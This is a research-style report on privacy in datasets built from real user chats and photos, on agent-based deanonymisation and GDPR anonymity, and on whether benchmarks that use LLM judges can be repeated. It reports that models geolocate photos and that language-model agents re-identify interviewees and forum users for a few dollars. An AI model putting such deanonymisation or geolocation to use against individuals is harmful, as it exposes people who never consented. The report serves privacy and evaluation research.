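In *VizWiz-Priv*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2019) examined 13,626 photos from VizWiz, an app that blind people use to ask about photos. These photos had been left out of the main VizWiz dataset because they had no question or because reviewers had flagged them as private. Annotators outlined private content in 5,537 of them, or about 12% of the 44,799 photos in the two sets combined.

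The rate is lower among photos that came with a question. Only 1,403 of the private photos had a question, while all 31,173 photos in the main dataset did, so at most about 4% of photos with a question showed private content. This lower rate is more relevant to question-answering benchmarks. Both rates depend on what counts as private, and two experts who checked 250 photos disagreed on about one in ten.

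Of the 8,862 private areas the annotators outlined, 58% were text, most often on loose papers, computer screens and letters. The rest were objects, of which 76% were faces and 15% were framed photographs. Many of these faces presumably belong to relatives, visitors or strangers who never agreed to the app's terms.

People often take a picture because of the private content in it. Of the 1,403 questions, 62% asked directly about that content, such as the number on a new credit card. A dataset that leaves out private photos therefore loses some of the requests that matter most to users.

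These rates may not hold for other users. Sighted people can check what is in a picture before they upload it, but they also deliberately upload private documents such as bank statements.

Users also ask about other people and their property. Chou and colleagues found that common topics in WildVision's chats include licence plates, working out where a picture was taken, and lookalikes and ethnicity.

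Models can also infer personal details that people didn't mean to reveal. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks*, a 2025 test on synthetic data, compared what models could infer from text alone and from text with images. The average score for guessing a person's sex rose from 18.5 to 92.9 when the models had the images, but income remained hard to guess.

### Finding where a photo was taken

A company can delete the coordinates that phones often store in a photo's file, but models can also infer the location from the picture itself. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, tested 25 models. The models did poorly on ordinary street views but reached 61% accuracy on images resembling social media posts.

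*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tested newer models on photos from DoxBench, a benchmark for location privacy. It tried to protect the photos by altering them so that GeoCLIP, a model that estimates where photos were taken, would place them somewhere else. The table shows the results when the false location was Australia.

| Model and photos | Gave a location | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Median error |
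|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original | 87% | 20% | 57% | 5.3 km |
| GPT-5, altered | 96% | 0% | 21% | 78.9 km |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original | 70% | 23% | 50% | 3.1 km |
| Claude Opus 4.5, altered | 80% | 0% | 27% | 33.5 km |

The percentages for the original photos are consistent with a sample of only 30, so small differences between the models mean little. But the alteration clearly helps, since neither model placed an altered photo within a kilometre of its true location. The models still placed more than a fifth of the altered photos within 25 km, which might be enough to identify someone when combined with their job or school. Anyone who altered a test set this way would also need to check that the changes didn't affect the models' scores on ordinary questions.

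### Personal details in text chats

Counts from text chats are higher but partly inflated. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) ran a commercial detector on 5,000 English WildChat conversations. It found identifying details in over 70% of queries, although WildChat's creators had already used a rule-based tool to remove such details.

Most of these details were names of people and organisations, and some of the people may be characters in stories that users asked for. The detector also mistook pieces of code for web addresses. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, a 2023 study of ShareGPT, a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations, suggests how common false alarms can be. The researchers read 200 conversations that a detector had flagged and found identifying details in 106. They favoured conversations with many flagged details, so the share could differ among flagged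 conversations in general.

The labels for rarer types of personal information in WildChat were more reliable. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that almost all the email and street addresses were labelled correctly, and many belonged to real people. One user had typed a real passport number.

Sensitive subjects that the detector doesn't look for may matter more. It flagged nothing when a user asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk, because the question contains no name or number. Not counting identifying details, GPT-4 labelled almost 15% of conversations as mentioning a sensitive subject, such as drug use or sexual preferences.

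Personal details were detected in about half of the translation requests, probably because people paste in whole letters and documents. People who photograph a letter for translation would disclose the same details, and removing them from an image dataset would require a tool that can read the text in the photograph.

### Identifying people after redaction

Removing names from a text doesn't always hide who wrote it. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about people's use of AI, with some details redacted. For *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li selected 24 interviews in which scientists discussed published work, then used a language model to search the web for that work. Li matched six to a specific publication. Some of the publications were theses, which have a single author, so the match also identified the interviewee. Each attempt took about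 four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) used an agent to try to identify the interviewees in 33 of the scientists' interviews. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct, though they couldn't fully verify this.

Lermen and colleagues tested the agent on 338 members of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities were known because they had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers from descriptions of these users, then gave the descriptions to the agent. It correctly identified 226 people (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile.

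These users hadn't tried to hide, so the rate is probably much lower for most people. In a harder test, researchers used a different method to match users across Reddit's film communities. When they required 99% of the matches to be correct, the method found only 2.8% of the true ones.

Most image conversations also contain far less text than an interview or a forum history. VisionArena's chats average 1.5 turns, and nobody could be identified from a single question about a circuit diagram. But its chat set has about 73,000 users, so if an agent could identify 1% of them, that would be about 730 people.

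The risk grows if someone can link several conversations from the same user. WildChat includes a scrambled version of each user's IP address, which hides the address but still lets people who use the dataset group conversations from the same connection. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) cites work showing that models can build more detailed profiles from several images than from one. For example, a street view, a school badge and a work screen may together identify one person, even if each alone would fit thousands.

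### When European law treats data as anonymous

The GDPR, the European Union's main data protection law, doesn't apply to anonymous information. The official standard for anonymity is in *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Under the guidelines, data is anonymous only if it isn't about an identified or identifiable person. Deleting names is therefore not enough if someone could still identify the person from the remaining data.

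The board adopted the guidelines as a draft on 7 July 2026. According to *Guidelines on the Anonymisation of Personal Data* (2026), a summary by the law firm SKW Schwarz, the public consultation was open until 30 October.

Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), another law firm's summary, explains that the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. For example, a summary of a chat may be personal data for a company that can match it to a user's account, but not for an outside researcher who has only the summary.

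A public dataset is harder to defend as anonymous because anyone can download it, including people who know the user. If an agent can search for a user's identity for a few dollars, as in the work by Li and by Lermen and colleagues, conversations that seemed anonymous in 2023 may not be anonymous now, even though the files are the same.

A release that fails the test may still be legal, but the GDPR applies to it, so the publisher needs a legal basis, such as consent, and has to respect people's rights over their data.

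The GDPR's current definition of personal data seems likely to stay. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October, in *Digital rulebook* (2026), that member states had agreed a position on simplifying the EU's data and privacy rules. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the definition but still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

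### What people agreed to

VisionArena relied on its terms of use for consent. Because the site had no registration, the operators probably couldn't contact users later to tell them about new risks.

In the VizWiz app's terms, the operators promised to remove personally identifying information before releasing photos, so Gurari and colleagues couldn't publish the private ones unchanged.

People who explicitly consent to the release of their conversations can still misunderstand how private they will be. Anthropic told Li that the interviewees had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised anyone who wanted anonymity not to share identifying details. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But Li points out that the script for one group of interviews assured people that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed to you".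 Someone could reasonably have taken this as a promise of anonymity.

People whose forum posts are used in a dataset may not know about it. In the ethics statement for HAERAE-Vision, Choi and colleagues report that they had approval from a university ethics board, filtered sensitive content and removed personal details. The statement says the posts were publicly available but doesn't mention asking the people who wrote them.

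Someone who publicly posts a photo to get help with a repair hasn't agreed to have it in a benchmark, although there is a reasonable argument for using the post because anyone could already read it. If they later delete the post, copies of the dataset will still contain it. Searching for the question's exact words may also lead to the original post and the person's account.

None of these arrangements covers everyone in the pictures. One Copilot user wanted help completing a mental health case worksheet from a patient's clinical details. The patient probably had no say in this, even if the user had accepted Copilot's terms.

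### What each safeguard removes

Safeguards differ in what they leave exposed and in how useful the remaining data is for testing models.

| Safeguard | Example | What may still be exposed | What a test set loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing whole items | VisionArena | Details that the filter misses | Requests about people |
| Masking part of an image | VizWiz-Priv | Clues in the rest of the picture | Answers hidden by the mask |
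| Eyes-off analysis | Copilot study | Unusual details in summaries | The images and the users' wording |
| Differentially private synthetic data | Imitations of user prompts | A limited amount about any one record | Rare requests and real photographs |

For VisionArena, Chou and colleagues used Google's image analysis software to remove content with faces or identifying details. They warn that automatic detectors make mistakes and ask readers to report anything private for removal. If 12% of 200,000 images had private content, the same share as in VizWiz, and the filter caught 95% of these, the release would still contain 1,200 private images. Removal on request helps only if someone notices the image, and it can't delete copies already downloaded.

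Removing faces also means that evaluators can't use VisionArena's released images to test how models respond to questions about people. A model should perhaps refuse to name a stranger in a photo, for example, but still tell a blind user whether their mask is on correctly.

Masking keeps more of the original picture. Gurari and colleagues masked the private areas and used software to fill them with invented content. They put masks of the same shapes on photos with nothing private, so that a detector couldn't learn to treat the mask itself as a sign of private content. The masked photos keep their blur and bad framing, but nobody can read a medicine label that has been masked.

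For some of these images, it might work better to replace the private details with realistic fake ones. An invented card number in the same place would preserve the task and give it a known correct answer. The editor would have to match the original blur, angle and lighting, because clean digits on a blurred card would make the question easier. This wouldn't work for a rash or a tattoo, where the private content is part of someone's body.

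### Eyes-off analysis

Ye and colleagues published no images in their eyes-off study of Copilot sessions. Software also removed names and contact details from the transcripts before a model summarised them.

Annotators read 200 conversations, about 0.5% of the sample, to check the summaries, so the method wasn't entirely eyes-off. Human labels for the conversations matched human labels for the summaries with an F1 score of 0.73, not far below the agreement between two people labelling the same summaries.

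But a summary can't replace the conversation in a test. A model can't answer a question about a receipt from a 50-word description of what the user wanted, and the description may not mention that the photo was blurred.

Summaries can still be revealing. One in the paper's appendix describes a user who wanted to turn screenshots of messages into a disability claim for the US Department of Veterans Affairs. That summary doesn't identify anyone by itself, but a summary of an unusual research project could be riskier, because Li used descriptions of such projects to match interviews to publications.

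### Differential privacy and synthetic data

Differential privacy provides a mathematical limit on how much a release can depend on any one record. Imagine two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one has an extra record. A randomised procedure M turns each into something publishable, such as a table of counts or a set of invented requests. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs S:

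> P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

This must also hold with D and D′ swapped. Smaller values of ε (epsilon) give more protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails.

Calling a dataset "differentially private" means little without the value of ε. Suppose a certain clue about someone would appear in the release 10% of the time if their request weren't in the data. With δ at zero and ε at 0.1, including the request could raise that to at most 11%. With ε at 1, the limit is 27%. With ε at 10, the limit is about 22,000 times the original 10%, which is above 100%, so it gives no useful protection in this example.

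The privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (2024) defines privacy by comparing datasets that differ by one prompt, so each prompt is a record. If δ is zero, the guarantee for someone who contributed ten prompts weakens to ten times the stated ε. A publisher can instead protect all of a user's data together, but this requires more noise. Neither approach properly covers bystanders. A teacher who appears in photos from 30 pupils is in 30 records that belong to other people.

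Synthetic data replaces the original records with invented ones. One way to generate it is private prediction, in which a language model reads private prompts while writing new text, and the method limits how much any one prompt can influence the output. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, 2025) describes such methods as aiming to keep the overall trends of the original data while protecting the people who contributed to it, and suggests that the synthetic data could replace datasets that now have only simple rule-based redaction.

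Overall trends are enough to publish the task mix, so a company could add random noise to its counts to protect users with almost no loss of accuracy. With a fixed list of capabilities, a standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε to each count. The Copilot sample has 859 sessions that combine code generation with reasoning. At an ε of 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4 sessions, and the pair's share stays at 2.0%. Protecting someone with up to 20 sessions would raise the standard deviation to about 28 sessions, or 3% of the count.

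The requests themselves are much harder to imitate because differential privacy hides whatever depends on a single record. If only one person asked for a cricket game based on a set of mockups, a strong guarantee prevents the generator from reliably reproducing that request, though the generator could still produce a typical request for an app. In the two-part formula, synthetic data can keep the first term small, but the second may grow as unusual wording and details disappear.

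The loss could be greater for images. WildDoc showed that photographing the same pages changed which models did best. If a generator made receipt images slightly cleaner than users' own photos, the synthetic set could therefore favour the wrong model, even with the right mix of tasks. A company with real image traffic could check for this by testing several models on both the original and synthetic sets, then publish the two rankings without the images.

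Evaluators could also combine pictures from volunteers with differentially private statistics on the share of each kind of use. The volunteers could photograph letters, labels and screens with invented names on them, and evaluators could weight the results to match the published shares. This would avoid most of the privacy problems and keep real blur and bad lighting. However, the volunteers would choose what to photograph for a study, so the set would probably contain few of the pictures that people send only when they expect nobody else to see them.

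## Whether results on usage data can be repeated and compared

Outsiders can't see the conversations behind a private study, so they have to take much of it on trust. Publishing the data avoids this problem, but developers can then train on it.

Repeating a result, checking it and comparing it over time are separate demands. Repeating a result means running the same test on the same model and getting about the same score. Checking it means that people outside the organisation that ran the test can do this too. Comparing results over time requires that any difference between scores from, for example, 2024 and 2026 comes only from the models.

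| | Public fixed set | Live arena | Private log |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Repeating** | Yes, while the judge is available | Only the calculation, from saved votes | Yes, until the company deletes the log |
| **Checking** | Yes | Partly, from released votes | Only if the company lets outsiders in |
| **Comparing over time** | Yes, if the items haven't leaked and the judge stays the same | Roughly, through models present at both dates | Yes, if the company keeps old conversations |

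Comparisons between repeated runs have to allow for inconsistency in the judge's verdicts. In one test in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at a setting meant to remove randomness. At that rate, 81 verdicts would change on a benchmark with 500 requests. If each change was equally likely to raise or lower the score, the overall score would typically move by about 1.8 percentage points between runs.

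### Judges that companies retire

VisionArena-Bench relies on GPT-4o to judge a model's answers against GPT-4 Turbo's. OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled GPT-4 Turbo and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o for shutdown on 23 October 2026, and OpenAI no longer lists either among its upcoming shutdowns. OpenAI will shut down two later versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. After that, anyone running the benchmark will need a different judge unless they can arrange special access.

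Newer benchmarks have the same problem. GPT-5 Mini, the judge for HAERAE-Vision, shuts down on 11 December 2026, about 16 months after its release.

Losing access to a retired reference model matters less than losing the judge, because evaluators can save the reference model's answers to the 500 requests and reuse them. The judge has to read every new model's answers, so evaluators need continued access to it. They can choose an open-weight judge, which anyone can download and keep.

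*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) presents software that runs several text benchmarks and lets researchers choose the judge model. On user votes for 20 closely matched models, the open-weight Gemma 4 31B agreed with users about as well as Gemini 3.1 Flash did, at roughly half the cost. Both had a kappa of 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is low, but the researchers reached only 0.2 when they judged 200 requests themselves. The test doesn't show whether an open-weight judge can interpret users' photographs well enough.

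### What a new judge changes

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three open-weight judges on the same research proposals, using text only. When Qwen 3.6 replaced Qwen 3.5, 37% of the proposals in the top 30% were different. The figure was 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral Small, whose new version gave 93% of proposals the same score. That version still wrote a different comment on each proposal, so someone reading the comments might not have noticed anything wrong.

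If a new judge adds the same amount to every score, subtracting that amount makes old and new scores comparable. No formula can do this if the new judge ranks the proposals differently, because two proposals with the same old score may have different new ones. In Zhang and Yang's data, converting the scores corrected the averages but removed less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores had changed.

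Some of the turnover is probably noise, since the judges' scores also varied a little when they scored the same proposal twice. Some may be improvement, because the new versions of Qwen and Gemma were much better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones. But even when a new judge is better, its scores are hard to compare with the old judge's.

Rankings of models should be steadier than rankings of single proposals, because many individual errors cancel out in an average. *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, had two Claude models re-grade 14 models that Gemini 3.6 Flash had judged. Neither judge moved any model by more than one place, and their rank correlations with the original were 0.991 and 0.987. Rerunning Gemini also gave 0.987, so changing the judge affected the ranking no more than running the same judge again.

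Other tests were less stable. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini re-grade ten vision-language models' answers to questions that mention objects missing from the picture. The top model stayed first and lost 0.78 points, but Seed-2.0-Lite lost 4.55. Seed-2.0-Lite often said that the object was missing but then gave a position for it or for something else, and the new judge graded such answers more strictly. In *Omni-Persona* (2026), a new judge's ranking of 11 models correlated with the old judge's at 0.91 on one measure but only 0.66 on recall scores for answerable questions, which the judge graded directly.

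Comparisons seem to be least reliable between models of similar ability. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a test built from real workplace sessions, found that capable judges agreed on which systems were strong and which were weak, but disagreed more about the middle of the ranking. They also disagreed more about visual outputs than about text. Weaker judges gave higher marks, so scores from different judges shouldn't be compared directly. Similarly, in *CLBench-V* (2026), a small Qwen judge gave the highest average score and a much larger one gave the lowest.

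A newer judge won't necessarily match users better, either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested judges on three sets of paired answers, including 1,997 battles from Chatbot Arena. Three successive upgrades of the MiniMax judge brought no reliable improvement on any of the sets.

The safest way to replace a judge is to have the new one re-grade every earlier model's saved answers. For VisionArena-Bench, that means 15,000 verdicts (15 models, 500 requests and two answer orders). This would cost about $4 at the text-only price that Lushtaku and colleagues report for Gemma, plus the cost of processing images. Evaluators have to save the answers in advance because they can't get new ones from a retired model.

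### Reference models that fall behind

A saved reference answer stays the same while new models improve, and this makes the test less sensitive. Chou and colleagues scored the same models against GPT-4 Turbo and against the weaker Claude 3 Sonnet:

| Model | Score against GPT-4 Turbo | Score against Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.7 | 86.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.5 | 86.3 |
| **GPT-4o's lead** | **13.2** | **0.5** |

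Scores tend to bunch up near the top of a percentage scale, but this is only part of the explanation. GPT-4o's lead fell from about 97 points to 7 on the arena rating scale, where the choice of reference shouldn't matter. When both models usually beat the reference, the verdicts provide little evidence of which model is better.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 reference models on a text benchmark. The strongest, o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 requests, so two-thirds of the comparisons barely helped rank the others. The benchmark put about 66% of model pairs in the same order as users' votes did when o3 was the reference, and 79% with the best reference.

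Very weak models also made poor references in their tests, and every reference model in a fixed benchmark eventually becomes weak compared with newer ones. GPT-4 Turbo, the reference in VisionArena-Bench, ranked fifth of 16 models on that benchmark in 2024. A leading model from 2026 would probably beat it on nearly every request.

Even with a good reference, 500 requests may be too few for close comparisons. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that it takes 1,012 to 1,372 requests to detect a model that wins 55% of the informative comparisons, and 251 to 341 to detect one that wins 60%.

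Switching to a stronger reference model spreads the scores out again, but the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. Versions 0.1 and 2.0 of the text benchmark Arena-Hard use different requests and different reference models. When Lushtaku and colleagues ran both versions with the same judge, Qwen3.5-9B scored 81% on the first and 50% on the second. Without the version numbers, a reader could mistake this for a sharp drop in the model's quality.

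### Deleted images and changing traffic

Removing private images that readers report to Chou and colleagues can change the test set. If ten of the 500 items were removed, a model that had answered 250 correctly could score between 49.0% and 51.0%. This small change could reverse the ranking of two models with close scores. The publisher can avoid the problem by saving each model's result on every item and recalculating old scores on the remaining 490.

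A live arena keeps getting new requests, which makes it hard to memorise, but its ratings from different dates are based on different users, requests and opponents. Suppose a new model wins 70% of caption battles and 90% of coding battles against an old one that stays on the site. If coding makes up 20% of requests, the new model wins 74% of battles overall. If coding rises to 50%, it wins 80%, and its lead grows by about 59 rating points although neither model has changed. Requests in Chatbot Arena's vision ranking shifted in this way in 2026, when they became harder and included more coding.

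Ratings from different dates can be linked through older models that appear in both sets, but there may be few of them. Lushtaku and colleagues combined four public collections of text-arena votes and found only one model that appeared in all four. They also used a judge to estimate ratings from saved battles, which makes the result repeatable, but the estimates were off by 54 points on average. A 54-point lead means winning about 58% of battles, so this method can't reliably separate models with close ratings.

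### What happens when developers train on the data

VisionArena's release let other researchers check its results and gave developers 200,000 chats to train on. An experiment by Chou and colleagues shows how such training can affect scores. They trained one copy of Llama 3.2 11B on VisionArena conversations and another on 100,000 examples from LLaVA-Instruct, an older training set.

| Test | Meta's chat version | Trained on VisionArena | Trained on LLaVA-Instruct |
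|---|---|---|---|
| WildVision-Bench | 47.2 | 56.9 | 10.4 |
| MMMU | 50.7 | 43.0 | 27.9 |
| MMMU-Pro | 28 | 27 | 12 |
| HallusionBench | 48.6 | 45.2 | 38.7 |
| MME, perception | 1421.7 | 1437.0 | 1067.6 |
| MME, cognition | 327.5 | 345.4 | 262.1 |

The paper's headline gain of 46 points on WildVision-Bench is over a copy of the model trained on LLaVA-Instruct, which shows that VisionArena is much better training data than LLaVA-Instruct. The paper also reports a 17-point gain on MMMU, but the scores in its table differ by 15.1. Meta's own chat version is a tougher baseline. The model trained on VisionArena scored 9.7 points higher than Meta's version on WildVision-Bench and 7.7 points lower on MMMU. Meta's scores are "author-reported", so differences in test conditions may explain part of either gap.

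Chou and colleagues argue that contamination doesn't explain the gains. They searched the chats for near-copies of benchmark questions and found matches for 0.4% of MMMU, 1.3% of MMMU-Pro and none of MME or HallusionBench. But the search didn't include WildVision-Bench, where the gain was largest. It also compared only the wording of the questions, so it would have missed any test images that appeared in training. Copied items seem unlikely to account for all 9.7 points, since the two sets of requests came from different sites.

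The training answers came from 16 models, four of which were versions of GPT-4o, and GPT-4o is also the judge for WildVision-Bench. A more serious possibility is therefore that a model trained on these answers learns to imitate a style that the judge scores highly. It may also learn to write at length, because answers in the chat set average 634 tokens, and the judge seems to give long answers higher scores.

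MME has fixed answers, so better style can't easily explain the model's gains there, but those gains were only about 1% for perception and 5% for cognition. The model did worse than Meta's on HallusionBench and about the same on MMMU-Pro. There is little sign that it became better at understanding pictures. Most of the gain on WildVision-Bench probably comes from answering the way arena users and the judge prefer.

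Some of that still serves users better. The user who wanted a row of a sudoku grid with spaces between the digits needed a model that follows instructions about format. Researchers could separate this from imitation by training a second model on the same requests, with answers that are just as correct but shorter and plainer. People could then check both models' answers for errors and missed instructions. If the first model won more votes without doing better on these checks, its advantage would be mostly style.

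A fixed test set can become less useful even if no one cheats. As more developers train on arena conversations, scores on arena-like tests will rise faster than the quality of answers to other people's requests. Comparing scores from 2024 and 2026 would then overstate how much models have improved for a hospital or an office.

### Hidden and refreshed items

Keeping some items hidden makes leaks easier to detect. Lu and colleagues annotated 50 items as a preview of WildVision's planned hidden set, but 50 would be too few to catch most leaks. If a model scored 60% on the 500 public items and 50% on 50 hidden ones of the same difficulty, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 500 hidden items, the standard error would be about 3 points, and the same gap would be strong evidence that the public items had leaked.

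Testing a model through a company's service sends the hidden test items to that company, so they don't stay completely hidden. Replacing them regularly limits the damage. ComparIA, the French government's text arena, is one existing source that could supply new ones. Its dataset grows continuously, and Lushtaku and colleagues suggest using it to test models on requests made after the models were trained.

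Each new version of a test set should keep some items from the previous one. An evaluator could replace 100 of the 500 items every few months and run several older models on both versions. If all the older models scored about three points lower on the new version, the new items would just be harder, and the evaluator could adjust for that. If some dropped ten points and others gained, the new version would be measuring something different, and the evaluator would have to retest every model on it.

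### Testing inside a company

Some logs will never be public, but outside evaluators could still work with them in a company's secure system. The evaluators would choose a random sample of conversations, score it with their own software and take out only the totals. Ye and colleagues analysed the Copilot conversations in a secure environment like this, but it wasn't an outside check, because most of the team worked for Microsoft and the lead researcher was an intern there.

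Such a test would be hard to use for comparing different companies' models, because sending users' photographs to a competitor's servers could break the promises made to those users. The evaluators might be limited to the host company's models and open-weight models that run inside the system. Repeating the test later would also depend on how long the company keeps the conversations, and Ye and colleagues worked under strict retention rules.

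Publishing the share of use that each task accounts for is much easier for a company. Others can then build public tests with the same mix of tasks, much as SnapBench and MiroEval already draw on patterns of real use. Outsiders can rerun these tests, but they can't check the private counts behind them.

Comparisons of task shares over time also depend on which model assigns the labels. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o-mini, which labelled the Copilot sessions, on 14 January 2027. If a different model labels a later sample and finds more coding requests, users may be making more of them, or the new model may use the coding label more often. If Microsoft still has the 2024 summaries, it could find out which by relabelling them with the new model.
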